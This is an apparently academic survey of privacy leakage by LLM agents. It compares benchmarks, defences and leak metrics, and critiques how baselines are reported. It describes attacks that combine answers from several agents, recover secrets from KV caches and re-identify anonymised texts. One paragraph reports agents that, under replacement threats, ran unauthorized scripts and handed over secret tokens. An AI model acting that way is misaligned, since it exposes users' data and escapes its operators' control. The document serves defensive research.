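The share of tasks on which Claude Opus 5 leaked information was 11.1 percentage points lower in Claude Code than in OpenClaw, and its task success was almost the same. GPT-6 Astra had slightly lower task success in the framework where it leaked less. The frameworks differ in many ways, so these comparisons don't identify which feature caused these differences.

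Across all 12 agents, the correlation between task success and leakage is 0.44, close to the figure in *CI-Work*, but with so few agents the 95% interval includes zero. Task success also varied by only 5.5 points. When nearly every agent completes a benchmark, the results can show that good performance is possible with less leakage, but they provide little evidence about how leakage changes with ability.

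The leak rates are higher than they would be in ordinary use because Guo and colleagues wrote instructions that encouraged oversharing, such as requests for a self-contained briefing, and kept only the tasks on which GPT-5.6 Sol leaked.

*Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) reports a similar mix of results for single agents working across a user's apps. The study tested 15 agents on 117 tasks, with no attacker. Utility was the share of tasks in which the agent included every necessary item, and leakage was the share in which it included any forbidden item. The correlation between utility and leakage was 0.49, just short of statistical significance.

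Agents with utility above 75% leaked in between 14.0% (Claude Opus 4.7) and 98.3% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) of the tasks they attempted. These rates exclude refusals because an agent can avoid leaks by refusing tasks. GPT-5.4 leaked in 18.8% of all tasks but refused 41.9% of them, so it leaked in 32.4% of those it attempted.

### Role, reasoning and conversation length

In *Loose Lips*, average leakage ranged from 0.9% to 4.0% across sender models, but only from 2.3% to 2.6% across receiver models. Completeness also varied little with the receiver, from 31.9% to 35.0%. In conversations without an attacker, the model that holds the private information therefore seems to matter much more than the one that asks for it.

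Sharma and colleagues found that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, leaked slightly more than similar models without reasoning. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 leaked 4.0% with reasoning and 3.6% without, and the 8-billion-parameter version leaked 2.2% with reasoning and 1.8% without. The reasoning versions also shared more of what the task needed, especially at the larger size, where completeness was 33.0% with reasoning and 27.8% without.

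More reasoning doesn't always increase leakage, though. When *CI-Work* varied GPT-5's reasoning effort from low to high, leakage fell slightly and conveyance hardly changed.

Qwen3-4B-Thinking leaked more in longer conversations. Without a privacy instruction, it leaked about 1.6% of inappropriate attributes in one-turn conversations and 5.0% in six-turn ones. With a privacy instruction, the rate rose much less, from 1.9% to 2.8%. Llama 3.1 8B's rate rose only from 0.6% to 0.8%.

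Sharma and colleagues say that both reasoning models they tested at the two conversation lengths leaked more in the longer conversations, but their detailed results for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 show no increase. The effect of length therefore varies between models, although *Got a Secret?* also reports more privacy violations when social interactions last several turns.

In the six-turn conversations, leakage usually peaked in the first or second turn and then declined. The total still rose because later turns revealed new details.

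### Correlation across models and cost within one model

Suppose Model A conveys 60% of necessary facts and leaks 5% of private ones, while Model B conveys 90% and leaks 20%. Model B may just write longer messages, which contain more of both kinds of fact. The comparison doesn't predict how many necessary facts Model B would convey if a developer made it leak less. The share might fall to 60%, or it might stay at 90% if the private facts weren't helping with the task.

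Answering that question requires changing something about one model and measuring its completeness and leakage again. Sharma and colleagues changed the prompt. One of the prompts they tested stressed that the task had to succeed and that the agent should share every necessary fact but nothing private. Across the seven models, average completeness rose by 5.7 percentage points and leakage by 0.9, so this prompt made the agents share more necessary facts and more private ones.

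A privacy prompt barely changed average completeness, which was 33.5% with the prompt and 33.2% without it. Sharma and colleagues report that the prompt cut leakage by 60.67%, but this doesn't fit their results for individual models. Qwen3-4B-Thinking had the largest absolute drop, about 2 percentage points, or 43% of its leakage. In four of the other models, leakage fell by at most 0.2 points. The prompt seems to have reduced leakage without lowering average completeness, but by less than the reported 60.67%.

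Pressure can also increase leakage without improving performance. In *CI-Work*, when GPT-5 was asked to be thorough and concrete, leakage rose and conveyance began to fall. A stronger version, in which the user pointed to specific sources of information, almost doubled the case-level leak rate. In the paper's example of this version, the manager tells the agent to mention that Ethan's promotion may be delayed, so some of these leaks may be the agent following its user's instructions.

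In a preliminary experiment by the software company AE Studio, coding agents gave up secret tokens when other agents offered to help with stalled tasks (Udinmwen, 2026, *Replacement threat drives AI agents to execute unauthorized scripts*). Agents told they would be replaced if they failed also ran untrusted scripts twice as often.

Other experiments added a protective measure to a model and recorded its effect on leakage and utility. Goel and Gurevych's figures below are averages for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-v4-Pro.

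| Test | Model and protective measure | Leakage before | Leakage after | Utility before | Utility after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CI-Work* | GPT-5, told to withhold sensitive information | 11.2% | 9.0% | 93.0% | 81.0% |
| *CI-Work* | GPT-5, told to consider the sender's and recipient's roles | 11.2% | 9.0% | 93.0% | 84.9% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Ministral 3 3B with PrivacyChecker | 51.7% | 24.2% | 82.3% | 79.6% |
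| Zheng and colleagues | SmolLM3-3B with PrivacyChecker | 53.7% | 43.5% | 78.1% | 78.5% |
| Goel and Gurevych | Three models, told to identify the recipient and what suits them | 51.7% | 16.2% | 63.2% | 86.3% |
| Goel and Gurevych | Three models with an external filter | 37.7% | 10.2% | 63.3% | 22.5% |

Goel and Gurevych's two measures have different starting leak rates because the figures for the recipient prompt exclude refusals and the figures for the filter include them.

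The trade-off varied greatly. GPT-5 leaked about 2 points less but lost 8 to 12 points of conveyance, while Ministral leaked 27.5 points less and lost 2.7 points of utility. With the recipient prompt, the three models leaked much less and included the necessary items more often.

Goel and Gurevych tried two other prompts, one of which told the agent to read only what the task required. Both also reduced leakage and raised utility. Utility may have risen partly because GPT-5.4 attempted tasks it had previously refused. But leakage fell for all three models even with refusals excluded, so the prompts must have made the models better at choosing what to share.

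The external filter failed because it checked each message without knowing the task, so it removed necessary items along with private ones. PrivacyChecker had little effect on utility in Zheng and colleagues' results, but in the PiSAs workplace scenarios it made GPT-5.6 Sol gather far fewer of the necessary facts.

Reducing leakage without losing utility proves that the model had been revealing more than it needed to. A reduction that lowers utility is weaker evidence, because another method might have achieved the same privacy with a smaller loss. GPT-5's utility losses in *CI-Work* therefore reflect the two particular prompts tested, and the same privacy might be possible with smaller losses. With Goel and Gurevych's recipient prompt, agents still leaked information in 16.2% of the tasks they attempted, and preventing those leaks without losing utility might be harder.

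## What can an untrusted model learn that a leak rate does not count?

Suppose a midwife asks a local model for help with a complaint about her shifts. The local model removes her name, hospital and phone number, then asks the cloud model to draft a complaint from a midwife in a particular town who turns 40 on 9 March. If the list of private attributes contains only those three details, the leak rate is 0%.

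The request may still identify her. If the town has 60,000 residents and one in 1,000 is a midwife, the town has 60 midwives. The chance that any of the other 59 shares her birthday is about 15%, even ignoring the year, so she is probably the only match. A staff directory and a birthday message on social media could be enough to find her name. Neither PAAC's verbatim search nor an LLM judge given only the listed attributes would detect a leak.

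Adding her job, town and birthday to the list wouldn't fully solve the problem, because a leak rate counts each detail separately and the risk comes from combining them. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) cites an estimate from 2000 that ZIP code, gender and date of birth together single out about 87% of the US population. *SurrogateShield* (2026), a tool that replaces private details with false ones, checks requests for this combination and nine others, but a fixed set of rules can't cover every mix of job, place and event.

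### Putting a name to an anonymous text

Wen and Li tested how often AI agents can identify the person behind an anonymised text. They generated 822 interviews about using AI at work, each based on public information about a real person who had posted on Reddit, and removed direct identifiers. They told models to name the interviewee, in most cases with web search. The five strongest configurations named the right person in 47.0% to 48.3% of the interviews. Three open-weight models did so in 15% to 28% of them without search.

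Masking names, places and organisations gave little protection. In a sample of interviews where models had already identified the speaker, at least one model still named the right person in 85.3% of cases after masking. The models' confidence ratings also separated correct guesses from wrong ones. For six configurations with search, 18% to 45% of all proposed names were correct, compared with 89% to 97% of high-confidence names. A provider could therefore scan many requests and keep only the high-confidence matches.

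These rates are probably much higher than they would be for ordinary chat requests, because everyone in the test had a public web page and the models had a whole interview to work from. When Wen and Li examined 1,250 real anonymised interviews released by Anthropic, they verified matches for only 43 (3.4%). That figure could be too low, because they had no list of the interviewees' real identities to check against.

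The wording of a request can also reveal its author. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026) tested whether a provider could identify the author of an anonymous prompt from its text. Rewriting tools, including one designed to scrub prompts, had a negligible effect on the provider's success.

### Estimating how many people fit a description

Another approach is to estimate *k*, the number of people who fit the details in a message. If *k* is 60, a random guess among them has a 1 in 60 chance of being right. In *Beyond Direct Identifiers*, Li and colleagues estimate *k* for the prompts that PAPILLON's local model sends to the cloud:

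1. A language model extracts personal details that population statistics cover, such as jobs, towns and ages.
2. It puts them in order, so that the estimate for one detail can take account of earlier ones.
3. GPT-5-mini estimates the starting population and the share of people who fit each further detail.
4. Software multiplies these numbers together.

For the midwife, the expected number of matches would be 60,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/365, or about 0.16. Most towns of this size would therefore contain nobody who fits, so a real person who does is probably the only one.

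The researchers convert *k* into a score, log₂(*k*) / log₂(400 million), where 400 million is their figure for the number of English speakers. The score is 0 if only one person fits and 1 if everyone does. Without the logarithms, a *k* of 1,000 and a *k* of 100,000 would both score almost zero, instead of 0.35 and 0.58.

They also collected 166 real requests in which users reveal something about themselves, sometimes without any standard identifier. One user wanted website text for a piano store, with keywords for Nashville and Middle Tennessee. The request contains no name, but few businesses could fit the description, and the cloud model needs the location to write the text.

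Li and colleagues used these requests to tune PAPILLON's instructions for reply quality and a high *k*, then tested the tuned system on PUPA. The table shows the results, with *k* multiplied by 100.

| Local model | Quality | Leak rate | *k* score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 48.1% | 33.3% | 74.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.4% | 11.0% | 95.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.8% | 35.8% | 94.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 45.6% | 62.1% | 94.5 |
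| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 64.8% | 63.0% | 94.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 79.7% | 66.5% | 89.4 |

Llama 3.2 3B is the most private model by both leak rate and *k* score, but the two measures rank the other models differently. Llama 3.2 1B has the second-lowest leak rate and by far the worst *k* score. Qwen 2.5 1.5B leaks 63.0% of the listed attributes and has the second-best *k* score. Tuning, which did not penalise leaks, raised the leak rate of Qwen 2.5 7B from 35.1% to 66.5%, while its *k* score fell by only 4.3 points.

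Part of the explanation may be that the *k* score leaves out some of the most revealing details. The extracting model is instructed to skip full addresses, phone numbers and email addresses, because population statistics don't cover them. If a prompt contains too little information for an estimate, *k* defaults to 400 million. A prompt that revealed only a phone number could therefore get a perfect score. Li and colleagues propose *k* as an addition to the leak rate, and these results show that it would be a poor replacement.

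The averages are also hard to interpret. A score of 95 could mean that about 150 million people fit every prompt, or that 95% of prompts fit everyone and 5% fit a single person. Knowing how often the default applied would help, but Li and colleagues leave that to future work.

The researchers also have not checked the estimates against real population figures. The *k* score tends to fall as a request contains more identifiers, but they point out that the method would probably produce this pattern even if the estimates were inaccurate. Treating related details as independent can also make *k* too low, which exaggerates the risk rather than hiding it. For example, if a town has 60 midwives and half its residents are women, multiplication gives 30 female midwives, although nearly all 60 may be women.

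### Secrets split between agents

In a system with several agents, the details that together reveal a secret may never appear in the same message. *Agents That Know Too Much* distinguishes inference, where one response is enough to deduce a secret, from composition, where it takes two or more responses.

In an example from *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025), one company agent can match customer numbers to names, another holds the purchases made under each number, and a third handles insurance claims. Someone who questions all three can work out that John has bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test but has no diagnosed heart condition. They can then infer that he may be worried about his heart, although no agent holds that information.

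Patil and colleagues built 119 scenarios like this one. An attacking agent running on Qwen3-32B questions the others, then states its conclusion. It succeeds only if its conclusion matches the hidden fact. The attacker receives a correct plan for whom to ask and what to ask for, so it may do better than a real attacker who has to work this out. But an attacker that narrows the secret to two possibilities gets no credit.

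The scenarios also include harmless conclusions that require the same kind of combination, to test whether a defence blocks useful work. The researchers compared two main defences with agents that only reasoned step by step. In the theory-of-mind defence, each agent estimates what the questioner already knows and refuses if its answer could complete a secret. In the consensus defence, the agents share their records of questions and answers and vote on each new question, and a single vote against it blocks it.

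| Agents' model | Defence | Secrets protected | Harmless conclusions reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Reasoning only | 31.1% | 68.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | Theory of mind | 88.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | Consensus | 86.5% | 70.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoning only | 34.1% | 65.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Theory of mind | 96.6% | 52.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Consensus | 89.9% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5 | Reasoning only | 70.5% | 63.6% |
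| GPT-5 | Theory of mind | 94.2% | 61.6% |
| GPT-5 | Consensus | 88.0% | 66.3% |

With reasoning only, Qwen and Gemini seem to have protected almost nothing. The questioner failed to reach 31.1% of the secrets held by Qwen's agents and the same share of the harmless conclusions. For Gemini, both failure rates were 34.1%. The failures on secrets were therefore probably ordinary mistakes in collecting and combining the facts.

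The theory-of-mind defence lowered success on harmless questions by 11.8 points with Qwen, 13.0 with Gemini and 2.0 with GPT-5. The consensus defence did not lower success compared with reasoning only, but it did compared with simpler defences that protected far fewer secrets. Qwen's agents reached 76.4% of the harmless conclusions when they had only a list of sensitive combinations to avoid, 6.2 points more than with consensus.

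Both main defences also rely on that list. In a real company, someone would have to foresee that purchases and insurance claims together reveal a health worry, which is harder than listing names and diagnoses.

Wu, Delattre and Cao (2026), in *Judging Before Propagation*, extend the idea to information that agents pass along. Their benchmark has 144 cases, some of which include labels for combinations of items that together reveal a protected fact. Before releasing an item, their system checks what each recipient has already received and which agents will get the item next. Compared with a check that considered only the immediate recipient's history, it cut unauthorised disclosures by 85.8% to 94.1% and kept 93.6% to 96.1% of the task accuracy.

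### Measuring leakage in bits

Mutual information, the reduction in uncertainty about a secret *S* from seeing an output *O*, can measure hints without a list of the words or combinations that might give the secret away. The formula is:

I(O; S) = H(S) − H(S | O)

H(S) is the uncertainty about the secret S before seeing the output O, and H(S | O) is the average uncertainty that remains afterward. In bits, H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s), where p(s) is the probability of each possible value s.

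Suppose a patient is equally likely to have diabetes or not, so the uncertainty about the diagnosis is one bit. A meal-planning agent recommends a sugar-free menu to 90% of patients with diabetes and 10% of the others. Anyone who sees a patient's menu can guess the diagnosis correctly 90% of the time. The remaining uncertainty is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or 0.47 bits, so the menu reveals 0.53 bits without mentioning diabetes. It would reveal nothing if both groups were equally likely to get the sugar-free menu, and the full bit if every patient with diabetes got that menu and nobody else did.

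*Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* applies this measure to sequences of two to five agents, each with its own sensitive information. It compares ordinary training with regularised training, which adds a penalty for mutual information between each agent's output and its sensitive information. The table shows the results for Llama 2 7B on medical exam questions, with leakage in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

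| Number of agents | Leakage, ordinary | Leakage, regularised | Benign success, ordinary | Benign success, regularised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.06 | 95% | 89% |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.08 | 93% | 87% |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 90% | 84% |
| 5 | 1.05 | 0.14 | 87% | 81% |

Estimated leakage roughly doubled when the number of agents rose from two to five. In these tests, regularisation cut leakage by 87% to 89% and lowered benign success by 6 points. The paper reports a drop in benign success of 5 to 9 points across its experiments, although its detailed medical and financial results show a drop of 4 to 8.

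The paper also derives an upper limit on leakage. If the output of agent *i* reveals at most εᵢ about that agent's own secret, the final output of *N* agents reveals at most

Σ 2^(N−i) εᵢ

With five agents and a limit of 0.1 each, the formula gives a total of 3.1. But the paper assumes that the secrets are unrelated and that later agents learn about earlier secrets only through the output they receive. Passing on an output can't add information about those secrets, so under these assumptions the total should be no more than 0.5, the sum of the individual limits. The formula therefore doesn't show that leakage doubles with each agent, and the evidence that longer sequences leak more comes from the experiments instead.

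The experiments can only estimate the leaked information, because an exact calculation requires the probability of every possible output for each possible secret. Those probabilities are easy to calculate with two menus, but a model may never write the same paragraph twice, so researchers can't find them by counting outputs. The study instead trains a small network, called a critic, to tell real pairs of outputs and secrets from shuffled ones. The better the critic separates them, the higher the estimate. A low estimate may mean that little information leaked or that the critic was too weak to detect the leak, and small samples add error.

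In this study, the training penalty and the reported results use the same kind of leakage estimate, so the agents may have learned to hide information from the critic without removing it. Simulated attacks provide some reassurance, since with five agents, regularisation raised the share of attacks that failed from 21% to 70%. But 30% still succeeded when the estimated leakage was only 0.14.

Even an exact value for mutual information would be an average, which can hide serious harm to a few people. If 1% of patients have a condition, an agent that reveals every diagnosis leaks only 0.08 bits per patient, because that was the initial uncertainty about each diagnosis. Mutual information also does not measure contextual integrity, which depends on who receives the data and why.

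### Leaks through a model's internal data

Agents can also exchange information without writing text. As a language model reads, it stores sets of numbers called keys and values for each token, and uses them when it processes later tokens. Some systems pass this store, the KV cache, directly from one agent to the next. In a test in *LCGuard* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026), this was 4.1 times as fast as exchanging text.

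People can't read a KV cache, but Asif and colleagues trained a decoder network to reconstruct each agent's private input from the shared caches. An LLM judge then decided whether each reconstruction had the same meaning as the original. These are their results for four agents running in sequence on Qwen3-4B, using the PrivacyLens benchmark.

| Protection | Leak rate | Secrets recovered by the decoder | Helpfulness |
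|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.0% | 87.1% | 78.0% |
| PrivAct | 18.0% | 84.5% | 61.2% |
| Random noise added to the cache | 15.0% | 33.2% | 28.5% |
| LCGuard | 19.9% | 21.6% | 71.0% |

PrivAct trains agents to keep private information out of what they write but leaves the cache unchanged. LCGuard trains a small network to alter the cache before the next agent receives it, while a decoder repeatedly attempts to recover the secrets. PrivAct has a slightly lower leak rate than LCGuard, but the decoder recovered about four times as many secrets from its cache. Compared with random noise, LCGuard protected the secrets better and kept the agents much more helpful.

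The recovery rate depends on the decoder, so LCGuard's 21.6% is not an upper limit. In another test, with a weaker privacy setting, a small decoder recovered 28.5% of the secrets and a larger one recovered 36.5%. Some of the paper's other figures also need checking, because the helpfulness and recovery rates of all five methods for Llama 8B are identical to three decimal places on two benchmarks, which is very unlikely by chance.

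Internal data can also leak when a local model and a cloud model write an answer together. Only the local model sees the private context. At each step, both models give a probability for every possible next token, and the system combines the two sets. *Auditing and Mitigating Privacy Leakage in Cloud-Edge Collaborative Decoding* found that combining the probabilities of two Llama models raised accuracy on its medical benchmark from 50.1% with the local model alone to 66.4%.

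The data the device sends to the cloud can still reveal hints about the private context. In cloud-side fusion, the device uploads its probabilities. In edge-side fusion, the device combines the probabilities and sends back only the chosen token, which the cloud model uses to predict the next one.

The audit measures how much private evidence these signals expose. Private evidence means the phrases needed to answer the question, such as "pupillary constriction" in a question about which drug to give. The audit takes the 100 most likely tokens at each step, using the device's probabilities in cloud-side fusion and the cloud model's own predictions in edge-side fusion. With the Llama models, these lists included 68.5% of the evidence tokens in cloud-side fusion and 58.8% in edge-side fusion.

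Some of these matches would occur without any leak. An answer can run to 256 tokens, so the lists could contain up to 25,600 different tokens, a fifth of Llama's vocabulary. Common medical terms would probably appear in the cloud model's predictions even if the device contributed nothing. Measuring the leak therefore requires comparing these percentages with those for the cloud model working alone. The same comparison is needed for an attack in which the cloud model of a Qwen pair recovered about 40% of the words in the private context from the lists.

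The audit also tested a defence called CoVeil. In cloud-side fusion, it uploads a probability only when the expected benefit to the answer outweighs the loss of privacy. With the Qwen models, this reduced the share of evidence tokens exposed from 56.6% to 13.7% and lowered accuracy by at most 0.2 points. The 13.7% covers only the uploaded probabilities. The cloud also receives the answer as it is generated, and in edge-side fusion its predictions from that text alone included 43.0% of the evidence tokens.

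CoVeil did much less to reduce exposure in edge-side fusion. Lowering exposure from 43.0% to 40.4% reduced accuracy by 3.0 points, and lowering it to 25.6% reduced accuracy from 59.3% to 20.2%. The device has to send a token at every step, and the tokens that make the answer correct depend on the private context.

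## Why does the same method get very different leak rates in different papers?

Li and colleagues report that PAPILLON, in which a local model rewrites each request before sending it to a remote model, leaks 7.5% of private attributes. In later papers that use it as a baseline, its leak rate is sometimes above 90%.

| Source | Local model, and prompt where known | Private attributes | Detection and counting | Task | Leak rate |
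|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, tuned prompt | Details an LLM redacted | LLM judge, average over requests | 237 PUPA chat requests | 7.5% |
| Li and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B, tuned prompt | Same | Same | Same | 24.9% |
| Ryu and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B, released prompt | PUPA's list, if verbatim in the request | Exact text, pooled | 600 PUPA chat requests | 26.3% |
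| Ryu and colleagues | Qwen 3.5 2B, re-tuned prompt | Same | Same | Same | 59.1% |
| Ryu and colleagues | Gemma 4 e2B, re-tuned prompt | Same | Same | Same | 78.8% |
| Yuan and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Patient profile | Exact text, share of listed values | MedQA medical questions | 39.9% |
| Yuan and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Every number | Same | GSM8K maths problems | 78.2% |
| Yuan and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Every name | Same | CLUTRR family puzzles | 94.1% |
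| Yuan and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Names, order numbers, dates and more | Same, average of two policies | Airline tasks, in a tool loop | 92.4% |
| Wang and colleagues | Gemma 4 12B | Invented personal details | Share of cases with any detail sent | Emergency patients | 21.2% |

Chance doesn't explain the spread. Each request's leak rate lies between 0 and 1, which limits how much the rates can vary around their average. Even if they varied as much as possible, the 95% interval for an average leak rate of 7.5% over 237 requests would run only from about 4% to 11%.

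The remote models also differed, but that can't directly change the leak rate on a single-turn request. PAPILLON writes its outgoing prompt before the remote model replies, so the same prompt leaks the same details whichever model receives it.

### The local model and its prompt

The 7.5% is the best result from six local models, whose average leak rate was 22.0%. Before tuning, with the same prompts, their leak rates ranged from 17.4% with Llama 3.1 8B to 36.9% with Mistral 7B, so the choice of local model alone can change the leak rate by about 20 percentage points. Tuning the prompt can matter as much, since it cut Mistral 7B's leak rate to 11.9%.

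Ryu and colleagues' result for Llama 3.2 is close to a replication. They excluded 301 of PUPA's 901 requests, 300 of which were available for PAPILLON's tuning, so their test set includes at least 236 of the original 237 test requests. They used a different detector and averaged differently, but their leak rate of 26.3% is close to the original 24.9%. Most of the gap between 7.5% and 26.3% therefore seems to come from using a different local model with a different tuned prompt.

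The much higher rates for Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 have another cause. PAPILLON had no released prompt for these models, so Ryu and colleagues reran its official tuning script. They later tried the prompt released for Llama 3.2, unchanged, on both models.

| Local model | Leak rate, re-tuned prompt | Leak rate, released prompt | Quality preserved, re-tuned | Quality preserved, released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
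| Gemma 4 e2B | 78.8% | 28.7% | 87.0% | 85.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 59.1% | 31.4% | 68.5% | 65.7% |

Re-tuning the prompt raised Gemma's leak rate by 50 points and its quality score by 1.3. This is the clearest evidence for any single cause, because the model, the requests and the detector stayed the same. The leak rate probably rose because the error in reading the judge's verdicts hid many leaks from the tuning software. With the prompt that the software selected, Gemma was already copying about 75% of the listed details into the cloud request during tuning.

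The difference was even larger on Ryu and colleagues' second benchmark, a set of 160 prompts. PAPILLON with Gemma leaked 87.4% of the listed identifiers with the re-tuned prompt and none with the released one.

The leak rate of P2Skill's instructions also depends on which model runs them. Instructions selected for Gemma leaked 15.6% of identifiers when run on Gemma and 53.6% on Qwen. Those selected for Llama leaked 28.3% on Llama and 62.5% on Gemma. A leak rate therefore applies to a particular combination of model and prompt, not to a method in general.

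### Detectors and counting

In Ryu and colleagues' tests of PAPILLON, the leak rates from string matching and the LLM judge differed by 0.9 to 7.5 percentage points across the five combinations of model and prompt. These differences are large enough to reverse a close ranking, but far too small to explain a rise from 7.5% to 78.8%.

The way leaks are counted matters more in Wang and colleagues' results, where averaging the rates for four of the invented details lowers PAPILLON's leak rate from 21.2% to 5.3%. The lower figure is better than the one in PAPILLON's own paper, although the two papers use different tasks and attributes.

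Neither figure includes clinical facts that together could identify a patient. With Granite 4.2 8B as the local model, combining PAPILLON's messages from each patient's visits narrowed at least 91% of patients to ten or fewer people in a registry of 205,504.

### Attribute lists and tasks

The effects of the attribute list and the task are harder to separate, because Yuan and colleagues usually changed both at once. For both FinQA (the benchmark of financial questions) and GSM8K, however, they treated every number as private and used the same local model and detector. PAPILLON leaked 12.1% of the numbers on FinQA and 78.2% on GSM8K.

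The length of the text may explain this. FinQA questions come with tables of figures, and a short rewritten prompt can leave most of them out. PAPILLON's accuracy on FinQA also fell, from 48.0% without protection to 26.0% with it. On FinQA, PAAC, Yuan and colleagues' own system, leaked 54.8% of the numbers and answered 83.3% of the questions correctly. It leaked 13.4% on GSM8K, so the two systems' ranking on leakage reverses between the benchmarks.

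Many of these attributes are also needed to answer the question. In one test, the policy makes every noun private and the user asks what happens if you eat watermelon seeds. PAPILLON sent the question to the remote model unchanged, which counts as a leak, but without its nouns the question would not be worth answering.

Widening the list for the same task had little effect on PAPILLON. Its leak rate on the airline tasks was already 90.5%, so it had little room to rise, and it reached 94.4% when the policy added prices and products.

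Lists of private details can also omit some by mistake. Ryu and colleagues used text patterns to find the names in 40 banking requests and listed seven names. A rougher count found a customer's first name in 31 of the requests. Methods were not penalized for sending the names missing from the list.

### PAPILLON in a tool loop

Li and colleagues designed PAPILLON for single-turn requests. Yuan and colleagues extended it to call tools, then built a second version that repeatedly plans, acts and reads the result. Comparing the two versions isolates the effect of this loop.

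| Benchmark | Leak rate without loop | Leak rate with loop |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 39.9% | 39.5% |
| GSM8K | 78.2% | 86.3% |
| CLUTRR | 94.1% | 92.3% |
| Retail tasks, strictest policy | 93.1% | 95.5% |
| GAIA, strictest policy | 89.5% | 86.7% |
| Accounting questions with images | 67.0% | 85.8% |

Except on the accounting questions, the loop changed leakage by at most 8.1 points and sometimes lowered it, so it is not the main reason for the high rates. Tool calling itself may still be a reason, because both versions had tools and a tool needs exact values such as order numbers. Yuan and colleagues argue that a small local model struggles to hide these values without breaking the tool calls.

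The prompt could also matter. Their experimental configuration lists the models and decoding settings but not the PAPILLON prompt, so we can't tell from the results how much of the 92.4% would remain with a better prompt. Running the same version of PAPILLON on PUPA would help separate the effect of the prompt from that of the task.

### When a rival runs the baseline

Researchers who propose a new method normally run the older ones themselves, but they know their own system better and have usually spent longer improving it. Ryu and colleagues refined P2Skill's instructions over many rounds and chose the versions that leaked least on a validation set. They ran PAPILLON's official script once for each of two models.

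The main results keep the re-tuned prompts because a different tuning procedure would not have reproduced PAPILLON. This rule is defensible, but it puts 78.8% in the main table and 28.7% in an appendix. The choice also affects the comparison with P2Skill. On the set of 160 prompts, PAPILLON with Gemma and the released prompt leaked nothing and preserved quality on 95.6% of requests. P2Skill also leaked nothing but preserved quality on only 72.5%.

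Researchers sometimes have to fix a baseline's code to test it fairly. The official code for PRISM, a system that routes requests by privacy risk, loaded its examples incorrectly, so every call to the local model failed on medical, banking and tourism prompts. Ryu and colleagues corrected this before testing PRISM. They also disclose that their versions of two simpler baselines kept only the first 300 characters of the user's request when writing the final answer, which probably lowered those baselines' quality scores.

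Yuan and colleagues' loop raised PAPILLON's success rate under the strictest policy from 10.0% to 35.0% on GAIA and from 11.4% to 39.8% on the retail tasks. The 92.4% therefore comes from an adaptation stronger than the original pipeline, but still on a task that PAPILLON wasn't designed to do.

Developers' choices can also affect the leak rate they report for their own method. Li and colleagues compared six local models on the 237 test requests and reported the best one in the abstract. That model might have a somewhat higher leak rate on new requests, because the best of several results tends to be partly due to luck.

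### Written plans and overlapping data

Ryu and colleagues took their three hypotheses about how often P2Skill preserves quality from a written evaluation plan, which limits the freedom to pick favourable comparisons afterwards. The plan also set in advance what they could claim if P2Skill did not beat the local model alone, and they followed that rule when it didn't.

They used exact McNemar tests, which count only the requests on which two methods get different results. On 213 requests, only P2Skill preserved quality, and on 70, only Presidio+GLiNER (the pair of recognisers that inserts placeholders) did. If the methods were equally good, we would expect each to win about half of these 283 requests, so a split this uneven is very unlikely to be chance. They also corrected for running three tests, since each extra test adds another chance of a false positive.

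None of the confirmatory tests concerned leakage, for which the paper gives paired bootstrap intervals instead. Each interval is calculated by drawing 600 requests at random from the test set, allowing repeats, and comparing two methods on the same draw. This is done 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the differences form the interval. With Gemma, P2Skill leaked 7.1 points less than Presidio+GLiNER (interval 2.5 to 11.7 points).

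The test data were not entirely separate from the data used to develop the methods. Of the 600 test requests, 100 repeat the text of requests used to refine or select P2Skill's instructions. The same 100 also repeat requests from the rows used to tune PAPILLON's prompts, which gave PAPILLON a similar advantage. Ryu and colleagues planned an analysis without the duplicates but left it out.

The overlap could have lowered P2Skill's leak rate by roughly three percentage points at most. If the 100 repeated requests contain a sixth of the identifiers and P2Skill leaked none of them, its leak rate on the other 500 would be 18.7%, compared with 15.6% overall.

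The researchers had also seen some test results before they finalized the plan, including P2Skill's leakage on 150 of the requests. They disclose this, and also that they relaxed a limit during selection, which allowed the Gemma version to qualify. Few of the other papers give enough detail to check for such problems.

### Repeated runs and small benchmarks

Repeating a run on the same requests shows how much a system's results vary between runs, but not how much they depend on which requests are in the benchmark. P2Skill's leak rate ranged from 15.2% to 15.9% over three runs with Gemma and from 25.6% to 29.4% with Qwen. The Gemma runs differed by only 0.7 points, but the interval for P2Skill's advantage over Presidio+GLiNER is 9.2 points wide. Three similar runs can therefore make a leak rate look more certain than it is.

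The number of tasks usually matters more. The table shows 95% Wilson intervals for a case-level leak rate.

| Number of tasks | Interval if half the tasks leak | Upper limit if none leak |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 29.9% to 70.1% | 16.1% |
| 50 | 36.6% to 63.4% | 7.1% |
| 237 | 43.7% to 56.3% | 1.6% |
| 600 | 46.0% to 54.0% | 0.6% |

An agent that never leaks in a 20-task test could still have a true leak rate of about one task in six. Running each task three times gives less information than running 60 different tasks, because a task that leaks once will often leak again.

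Yuan and colleagues' 20 GAIA tasks were enough to show a clear difference in leakage between PAAC and PAPILLON with a loop, but not in task completion. They used the version of PAAC that pursues several lines of work at once. Its completion rate was 25.0 points higher than PAPILLON's, but the 95% interval runs from −1.7 to +50.0, so the true advantage could be zero or very large. Its leakage was 65.7 points lower, with an interval of 41.4 to 83.7.

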